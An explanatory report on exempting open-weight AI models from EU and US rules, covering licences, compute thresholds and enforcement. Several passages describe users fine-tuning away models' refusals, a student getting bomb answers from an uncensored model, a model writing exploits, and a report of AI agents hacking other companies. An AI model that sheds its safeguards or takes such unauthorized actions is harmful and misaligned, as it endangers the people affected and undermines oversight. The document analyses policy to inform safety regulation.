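# Exemptions for open-source and open-weight models from AI rules and liability

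## The case for and against exempting freely released models

Some developers of artificial intelligence publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep theirs on their own servers and sell access. AI laws require developers to do things such as document a model, test it or report accidents. Since 2022, first in Europe and then in the United States, legislators have argued over whether to exempt developers who give their models away from some or all of these duties. Supporters of an exemption fear that without one, only large companies would keep building capable models. Opponents answer that giving a model away is riskier than selling access to it, and that it is strange to reward the riskier choice with lighter rules.

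### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and they determine what the model produces for a given input. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another, and get answers back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it offline, without an account. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training.

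Releasing a model's weights takes control away from the developer. Copies spread over mirror sites and file-sharing networks, so nobody can recall them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* puts this problem at the centre of its case for special treatment. The developer also cannot see what people do with a copy on a private machine. Developers train most models to refuse requests for, say, bomb-making instructions, but a user who has the weights can train the refusals away with little skill or money. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts thousands of versions with the refusals removed. *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) describes an undergraduate who installed an uncensored derivative of Meta's Llama 2 on a laptop in 15 minutes and got compelling, if not fully coherent, answers about building a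 bomb. People also trick closed models into giving such answers, but the company can find and fix the flaw for every user at once.

Open-weight and open-source models differ, though much of the debate has used the terms interchangeably. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can study or replicate the work. Most leading downloadable models don't meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A free and open-source licence also lets anyone use the work for any purpose, whereas Meta's licence for its open-weight models forbade military use. An exemption for "open-source" models may therefore miss most of the models that people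 download or, if regulators read the term loosely, cover releases that reveal little beyond the weights.

The arguments also depend on whether an exemption lifts regulatory duties or liability, which people on both sides conflate. Duties require a developer to take steps such as writing documentation or running tests, and a regulator can penalise a developer who does not, even if nobody has been harmed. Liability allows someone who has been harmed to sue for compensation. A legislature can remove either one and keep the other, for example by lifting the duty to document a model while leaving its developer open to lawsuits.

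### Engler's argument

In August 2022 the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had written requirements for risky uses of AI, such as hiring or facial recognition, but none for models on their own. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, was considering a change that would also regulate general-purpose AI, meaning models able to do many kinds of task. Their developers would have to manage risks, govern their data, write technical documentation and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. The proposal explicitly covered open-source models. Alex Engler, a research fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued against it in *The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022).

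Engler argued that rules on releasing open-source models would add little protection, because the Act would apply anyway once somebody built a model into a hiring tool or a dangerous product. Such rules would also create considerable risk for developers. Regulators in different member states might interpret the duties differently, and after a disaster, the company whose product failed might sue the developers of the underlying open-source model to shift the blame. Either risk would give developers good reason not to release their models.

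That would matter, in Engler's view, because open models served two purposes that nothing else did. First, they spread influence over the technology beyond a few rich companies. His best example was BLOOM, a language model covering 46 human languages, which more than 900 researchers built under Hugging Face's coordination on a French government supercomputer. Second, they let outsiders do research that is not possible through an API, where users can only send in data and see the output. With access to the models themselves, academics had measured bias, compared how reliably models wrote code and estimated the carbon emissions from development.

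The Council's draft contained two exemptions that might have helped open-source developers, but Engler thought neither would. One covered models used only for research and development, but open-source developers mostly want to build things that people use. The other covered developers who banned misuse of their model and prevented it, which nobody can do after release. He preferred the Commission's approach, which exempted open-source AI until someone used it for a high-risk application. He narrowed his position in an interview with VentureBeat soon afterwards, saying that he wanted to exempt the act of open-sourcing but that a model put to a harmful use should face the same rules as any other.

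Engler identified two deterrents, regulators and lawsuits. An exemption from the Act's duties addresses the first, but by itself it blocks a downstream company's lawsuit only where the claim would have rested on a breach of those duties.

### From the Council's draft to the final Act

The Council did not take the advice. Its 2022 position covered general-purpose systems "including as open source software" and applied many of the requirements for high-risk systems to them. The European Parliament's 2023 text came closer to Engler's position. It exempted open-source components that a developer supplied outside a commercial transaction, and clarified that hosting a component on a public repository did not count as putting it on the market. But it excluded "foundation models", its term for roughly what the Council called general-purpose AI, from the exemption and gave them their own list of duties.

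On July 26, 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Open Future, LAION and EleutherAI published a position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. By Open Future's account, Parliament's rules for foundation models prompted the paper. Their objections were practical. A quality management system presupposes a final product and staff who know the law, and a typical volunteer project has neither. Parliament also wanted developers to log their resource use, which only whoever runs the computing cluster can measure, and to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI, a research group that started as volunteers building a public language model, had existed for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and it was unclear who in such a group would keep the documentation.

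The coalition's request was more modest than Engler's. It accepted baseline duties of transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model put into service or on the market. Heavier duties would apply only to models in commercial deployment or above a threshold that a new EU AI Office would set and review. Not everyone thought even this request was defensible. Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?*, quoted an AI expert who held that open source and safe deployment were incompatible because nobody could easily take responsibility for misuse.

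Negotiators from the Commission, Council and Parliament reached a compromise in December 2023. *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (Castro, 2024) recounts that they argued about open source until the final hours, partly because many of Europe's more successful AI startups had released open-source models. According to *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the exemption they settled on frees providers of qualifying general-purpose models from two documentation duties. It is not available for models with systemic risk, the Act's label for the most capable ones. The exemption is curious because it covers technical documentation, which the open-source organisations had offered in their coalition's paper to write for all their foundation models while asking for relief from other things.

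### Objections and replies

Engler's scheme regulates deployers, the people and companies that use an AI system in their work. Within days of the article, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raised an objection in an exchange that VentureBeat reported. She imagined Hugging Face hosting GPT-4chan, a model that its maker had trained to produce hate speech, and private individuals downloading it and flooding online forums with the output. A rule for deployers is of little use against people who are anonymous and already breaking the law. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal et al., 2023) raised a more serious concern, that people could use released models to obtain pandemic agents, and concluded that no safeguard would prevent this once future, more capable models were public. That was a forecast,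 made when the best open-weight models were far weaker than today's.

Engler largely conceded the point about malicious users, saying that the AI Act did not really address them. But he doubted that the Council's duties would either, because malicious users can still do harm with a well-built and well-documented model, and a developer whom the EU discourages can release the model elsewhere. He added that spammers had been using browser-automation software for twenty years and nobody had proposed to regulate its developers. This is a good argument against a documentation duty, which does not stop criminals, but a much weaker one against a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities and withhold it if it has them, because that duty would take effect before criminals could obtain the model.

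Bender also made a less dramatic objection that has held up better, which is that only the people who collected the training data can document it thoroughly. If the law exempts them, deployers can't supply the missing information, however strict the rules on deployers are. The coalition in effect agrees, since it accepts baseline documentation.

Harris, who had worked at Meta, published the fullest case against exemptions in the week of the final AI Act negotiations. He wanted developers to be liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of their models, with some liability for the sites that host them. He also wanted registration, risk assessment and independent audits for all higher-risk models, open or closed. He had set out to design special rules for open models but concluded that hardly any were necessary, because nearly every rule he could think of made sense for closed models too, though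 closed developers would find compliance easier. Harris did favour tiers, so that harmless models could be exempt. But he suggested classing a model as higher-risk if it cost more than $100,000 to train or had more than 10 billion parameters, which would have included EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. Thresholds at that level would exempt hobbyists but cover most of the projects that the coalition was trying to protect.

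Supporters and critics of an exemption both start from the fact that developers cannot prevent misuse of a model after releasing it. Engler concludes that the law should not require them to, while Harris concludes that they should not release a powerful model until they can show that nobody can repurpose it for harm. Neither argument deals much with the period before release, when the developer still holds the only copy and can do anything with it that a closed developer can. The Centre for Future Generations reports that OpenAI delayed an open-weight release to run more safety tests, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba then released comparable models without presenting equivalent evaluations. Companies can evidently test models before release, but at the time they could choose whether to do so. To be of much use, the tests have to cover the model with its safeguards removed, because some users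 will run it that way.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should follow what an actor knows and controls, and that openness alone should not earn an exemption. He uses an example from outside AI, a California law of 2025 that required operating-system providers to collect users' ages at account setup. That requirement suits Apple or Microsoft but not a volunteer-run version of Linux that may have no central accounts. Legislators revised the text so that distributing software under a licence that permits copying, redistribution and modification no longer made someone an operating-system provider. Under Slater's principle, AI developers should not have to monitor strangers' computers. But a developer who tests a model, finds it dangerous and releases it anyway should not be exempt, because that developer knew of the danger and controlled the release.

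### Engler's premises in 2026

In 2022, Engler wrote that very few open models came from non-profits, that the field depended on large companies, and that those companies would have less reason to release models as they commercialised them. Even so, people often remember his argument as a defence of non-profit projects, and BLOOM and EleutherAI were its most attractive examples.

The forecast about companies was wrong. Lambert's list of the main open-weight families includes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, and Amazon has since released an open-weight model named Ergo. Fully open research models such as EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo still appear, but the leading releases come from companies with commercial reasons for them. The Centre for Future Generations attributes Meta's releases to an interest in undercutting closed rivals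 by making capabilities cheap. This weakens the argument from deterrence, because Amazon can afford a compliance department, unlike the volunteers with no lawyer or legal entity whom the coalition described. The argument about concentrated power is stronger, since there are now strong alternatives to the closed American models, though Europeans who adopt the Chinese ones may only be replacing one dependency with another.

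The best open-weight models now trail closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, because the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. The measure also excludes models that closed laboratories have not released. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

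In cybersecurity the gap is wider, at six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026), which compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. That lag provides some protection, because it gives defenders time to patch the vulnerabilities that closed models find first. But GLM-5.3 is still capable of doing damage. In an experiment described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), it studied security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

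On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that hacking frameworks were widely available and that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". So criminals do use open-weight models, and Engler's assumption that rules on applications would catch the harmful uses fails for them, as Bender had said it would. However, the NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold API access. It added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. A 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that any US programme of risk review should include open-weight models, but acknowledges that some of the most disturbing incidents involved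 agents running on closed ones.

How much harm an exemption adds is harder to establish than the fact of misuse. It depends on which attacks would have failed or never started if the open model's developer had been required to test it, and on whether the attackers would have gone to a reseller instead. The NCSC's finding does not answer either question. Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written in late October after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He took reports of overstretched cyber responders as a sign of "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs, and expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

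## How to tell whether a model is exempt under the EU AI Act

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act contain the exemption that EU negotiators agreed in December 2023. They leave most of their key terms undefined, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply definitions. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission, which enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office, has said it will base its enforcement on them.

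### What the exemption removes

Article 53(1) imposes four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model and makes it available under their own name. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give information to companies that build the model into their own products. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

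An exempt provider does not need the technical documentation, the information for other companies or the representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, and must cooperate with the authorities. The reasoning comes from recital 102, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, which treats an openly licensed model as transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The Commission says the copyright and training-data duties stay because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. The summary partly addresses Bender's objection about training data, but an exempt provider does not have to record how it tested the model or what the tests found.

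The duties began on August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### Which models need an exemption

A developer needs the exemption only if its model is general-purpose. The Act defines such a model loosely, as one that shows "significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks competently. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP.

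Whether a model is general-purpose still depends on what it can do. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the compute threshold could be. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation. The smaller models it had used as references came from academic groups and non-profits doing research, and it did not consider those models typical of what the Act should cover.

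The duties also apply only to someone who supplies a model on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. Uploading a model to a public repository is one of the Commission's examples of supplying a model, and the uploader, not the site, counts as the provider. When a consortium builds a model, its coordinator is usually the provider. This partly answers the open-source coalition's question about who in a volunteer group would be responsible, but whether a volunteer project is engaged in commercial activity still has to be judged case by case.

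### Licence, information and payment

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption. The European Commission lists several terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on redistribution
- a requirement to obtain another licence once a product passes a certain number of users
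- separate commercial licences for particular uses

A licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. For security, the developer may also verify who is downloading the model, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. Usage information covers at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a developer needs to build it into a product. Training data and training code are not on the list, so a model can qualify without the data recipe that Mozilla looked for.

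To be exempt, a provider must also not monetise the model. Neither article mentions this condition, which the Commission takes from recital 103 and reads broadly. Under its reading, a provider monetises a model if it charges businesses but not academics, if users must buy support to get access, or if the only copy is on a website that charges visitors or shows them advertisements. Collecting personal data as a condition of access also counts, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. Premium versions and optional paid services do not count. So a company can apparently publish weights for free, sell API access to the same model and keep its exemption.

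### The systemic-risk ceiling

A model that poses systemic risk is not exempt, however openly it is released. The Act presumes systemic risk if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider must then meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 54, as well as those in Article 55. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

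A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite crossing the threshold. The Commission says this standard rises as capabilities improve, so the developer of an open-weight model that trails the best closed ones might have a valid argument. But the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the provider cannot base it on the model's safeguards.

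The count for this threshold is cumulative. It includes compute spent generating private synthetic training data, even data the developer discarded. It excludes compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A developer could therefore produce a strong model that stays under 10^25 FLOP because much of the compute went into its parent. That model would fall under Article 55 only if the Commission designated it.

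### A worked example

For many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, about two to run the model forward and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

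The training compute is well below 10^25 FLOP but well above 10^23, so the model is general-purpose if it is a normal language model. The company is exempt if it uses a licence without restrictions, publishes the required information and charges nothing. If it adds a clause requiring any product with more than 100 million users to get a separate licence, it loses the exemption, even if no product ever gets that big. It must then write the documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

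Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with this much compute poses systemic risk, so an open-source licence no longer exempts it. With the same amount of data, a model crosses the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 111 billion parameters.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. An error that large would not change any of these results, but it could change the result for a model with 100 billion parameters, whose estimated compute is 9 × 10^24. The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large open-weight models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the total would overstate the compute. Their developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running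 time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved.

### Modifying someone else's model

A company that fine-tunes a released model may become the provider of the new version. The Commission's indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For the 30-billion-parameter model above, the threshold is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, so a company that uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune it would become a provider.

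The first modifier has narrower duties than the original developer because, under recital 109, it has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If it releases the new version on qualifying terms, it should be able to claim the exemption too. The combined compute is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the systemic-risk presumption does not apply.

The second modifier avoids becoming a provider only if it can work out how much compute was used to train the original model. If it cannot, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the modifier becomes a provider. An exempt developer has to publish the model's architecture, from which others can work out the number of parameters, but it does not have to publish the number of training tokens. By withholding that number, the developer could leave users who modify its model unable to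 estimate the compute, and so make some of them subject to a provider's duties.

If the original model has systemic risk and its training compute is unknown, anyone who modifies it using more than a third of 10^25 FLOP takes on the systemic-risk duties as well.

### Products built on open models

Article 2(12) contains a separate exemption for AI systems. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program for screening job applications, and it usually contains a model. The Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, use a practice that Article 5 prohibits, or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. An open-source hiring tool is high-risk, so it is not exempt. An open-source chatbot must still be designed so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and an open-source image generator must mark its output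 as artificial in a form that software can detect. The Act imposes few duties on other systems, so Article 2(12) exempts developers from very little.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to simplify it and postpone deadlines. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The exemptions appear unchanged. The wording of Article 53(2) in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) matches the version quoted in the 2025 guidelines, and the systemic-risk threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

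Two of the changes affect open developers. The first is a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies from December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. Because the ban is in Article 5, the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not apply. The ban covers systems built to produce such material, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce it without significant technical modification. Under Recital 12 of the amending law, what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends on how the developer distributed the system, for example as an open-source release.

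The other change is to Article 25(4). Under the new wording, the maker of a high-risk system and whoever supplies an AI model for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. The article exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this would work when the maker downloaded the model and the developer has never heard of the maker.

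### Where the test goes wrong

Some licences are hard to classify. In its guidelines, the Commission says that a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing under similar conditions. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" if they are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. Meta's ban on military use could count as a safety term or as discrimination against a category of user. A developer whose licence has a clause like this cannot be sure whether its model is exempt until the Commission or a court decides.

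A developer may also claim that a model is open when it is not, which critics call open-washing. Calling a model "open" has no effect under the Act, but the provider is the first to judge whether its model qualifies for the exemption. A provider that wrongly decides its model is exempt will not write the documentation that regulators could have used to check that decision.

It is unclear how common this is, but Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Studying AI Act Mentions*. They searched for references to the Act in public Hugging Face repositories created up to September 2, 2026, a month after fines became possible. The search covered about 4.2 million descriptive pages ("cards"), a million discussions and more than 70 million change records. Two people classified every match by hand and found that only 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132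 change records really referred to the Act.

About four-fifths of those cards contained a short statement that the owner complied or that somebody else was responsible, usually with no explanation of how anyone had complied. Nine cards contained a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One of these nine described 10^23 FLOP as a limit in the Act itself, but this is only the Commission's rule of thumb. In one discussion, the owners of the image generator Stable Diffusion said they had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 partly to prepare for the Act.

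Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers stay silent because they think the open-source exemption covers them. They did not test this, but they cite an earlier study by Stalnaker and colleagues, which found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence. A model with no licence cannot qualify, since nobody has permission to use or redistribute it. The figure does not show how many models have no licence, because a developer may state one only in ordinary text. It also does not show how many of the declared licences would pass the Commission's test.

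The low counts are weak evidence of non-compliance. The search covered only English text that named the Act, so it would miss a copyright policy or training summary that didn't mention it. Many of the three million model repositories also contain small models or light modifications of other people's models, and the owners of these repositories have no duties under Article 53. A better study would check the licence, copyright policy and training summary of each model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

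The most serious problem is that the duties for models with systemic risk are written as if the provider still controls the model. The European Commission says that providers must assess and reduce risk throughout a model's life, including while people use it, and it can request that a provider recall a model. A provider can do little of this for copies that people have already downloaded. The AI Office also counts theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, which makes little sense for parameters that anyone may download.

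The one-third rule makes this worse, because removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it, so whoever does it normally does not become a provider. The Commission justifies the rule partly by saying that the original provider cannot foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. For an open-weight model, the sensible way to meet this duty is to test the model with its safeguards removed before releasing it, but the guidelines do not say this explicitly.

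### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The limit is the higher of the two amounts, so even a small developer could in principle face a €15 million fine.

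The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and noted that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. In November, the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

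Both companies keep their best models closed. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, or a case against the developer of a large open-weight model. In such a case, it would have to decide what continuous risk reduction means for a model that the developer can no longer change or withdraw.

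## How to tell which US rules cover an open-weight model

Congress has not passed a law that requires developers to test, document or license an AI model before publishing its weights. Federal policy consists of reports, an executive order and voluntary agreements. The binding rules come from states, chiefly California, New York and Illinois. Whether they cover a developer depends more on its training compute and revenue than on the terms of its licence.

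### Federal policy since 2024

In July 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, published a report on open-weight models at President Biden's direction. The agency examined how much risk public weights add beyond the risk from closed models and ordinary software. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

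The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic. Officials hoped American open models would become standards in business and research worldwide, and left each developer to decide whether to publish weights. Neither document changed anyone's legal duties.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that he had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier. The order gives agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks and deciding which ones to treat as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises the president, pushed for the clause that bars officials from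 using the order to justify a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, though Congress could still create one.

### The August testing framework

On August 4, officials previewed the testing framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only through anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it does not clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, and under a further provision it cannot be read as restricting them after their release.

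No official appears to have publicly explained the exclusion, and the testing procedure is no reason for it. During the 30 days, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. A developer that plans to publish the weights can do all of this before release. Federal testers can also download an open-weight model after release, as they have done with DeepSeek's, but by then everyone else can download it too.

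Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to sources quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Most of the published criticism concerned the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme worked. The administration's defenders cited national security and said the framework was still changing. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

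As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have confirmed that change or released the text. The available evidence suggests that open models are still outside the framework. This makes little legal difference to developers, because the programme is voluntary for closed models too. It matters more to the government, which has given up an early look at the models it will be least able to do anything about later. That fits poorly with the NTIA's advice to keep collecting evidence.

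Nvidia, a major open-weight developer, signed a separate voluntary accord in September 2026 along with SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have since agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by December 31. They also promised minimum standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, is not among the six.

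### What the state laws measure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the state laws apply a revenue test only to large frontier developers.

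Every frontier developer in California must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must normally tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. Only large developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 contains no exemption for open-weight models. Under the law, deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The law makes one allowance for openness, in that the framework has to cover the security of only "unreleased" weights, not published ones.

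New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both follow California's approach, and neither appears to treat open-weight developers differently. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois adds a requirement that large frontier developers get an independent audit every year from 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the audits the bill's main distinguishing characteristic.

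The revenue test works as a partial exemption for some open developers, because a laboratory that gives its models away may earn very little. It protects the volunteers and non-profits that the open-source coalition worried about in Europe, without requiring a definition of "open source". It does not exempt Amazon, Meta or Nvidia, which can afford to comply.

The compute test is less reliable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. A company with Anthropic's methods could therefore publish the weights of a model that was recently among the best in the world without becoming a frontier developer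 in any of the three states. The same gap exists for closed models, but their developers can withdraw them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it implements SB 53.

### One model under three state laws

The earlier example, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is well over the EU's ceiling of 10^25. It is below the 10^26 threshold used in California, New York and Illinois, so it does not make its developer a frontier developer in those states, whatever the developer's revenue.

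Now suppose the company trains the same model on 45 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) = 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP

The company is now a frontier developer. If it earns $200 million a year, in California it must publish a report on the model and report incidents, but it doesn't need a risk framework. It is also too small for the heavier duties in New York and Illinois, including the Illinois audit. If it earns $2 billion a year, it needs a framework in all three states, must report incidents to New York within 72 hours, and must pay for an annual audit in Illinois from 2028. All of this stays the same if the company publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence.

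A hobbyist who downloads and fine-tunes an open-weight model does not become a frontier developer in California, because the definition depends on how much compute the person has used or intends to use. This test is simpler than the EU's one-third rule, but it leaves nobody responsible for reporting on a modified version that is more dangerous than the original.

### An exemption based on the licence

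California has written an explicit open-licence exemption into a different law, AB 1856, which revised the age-check rules and is the revision Slater uses as an example. AB 1856 exempts distributors whose licences allow copying, redistribution and modification. It also limits the rules to stand-alone operating systems and consumer applications, so people who contribute components have no duties under them. Colorado took a similar approach.

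A developer can apply this test by reading the licence, without estimating compute or revenue. The test suits a duty that volunteer projects often cannot perform, but it would work badly in SB 53, because a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations can assess the model's risks before release, whatever licence it chooses.

### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would add federal duties, and most would let officials block a release in some circumstances.

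| Proposal | Could officials block a release? | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, temporarily, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | No relief in the sponsors' summary |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Yes, but the company could go to court | Unknown, as there is no published text |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Apparently, in an emergency | No mention in the sponsors' announcement |
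| S. 2938, 2025 | Yes, until the developer complies with a testing programme | Open-source release counts as deployment |
| H.R. 8094, March 2026 | No, it concerns disclosure | "Fully open-source" models exempt |

The FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, 2026) is the most detailed. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and, like SB 53, treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that first sells access to a model and later publishes the weights may have to reassess the model's catastrophic risk and publish a new report. This is sensible because safeguards that work on a company's servers may not work once the weights are public.

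The bill's size tests differ from the states'. A developer needs only $50 million in revenue over three years to count as "large", but it must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would need a published framework and an annual audit. The company with $200 million in annual revenue would be in this group if it had spent that much on AI. A well-funded laboratory that gives its models away could therefore avoid the heavier state duties but still have to meet the federal ones. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessments by a licensed outside organisation.

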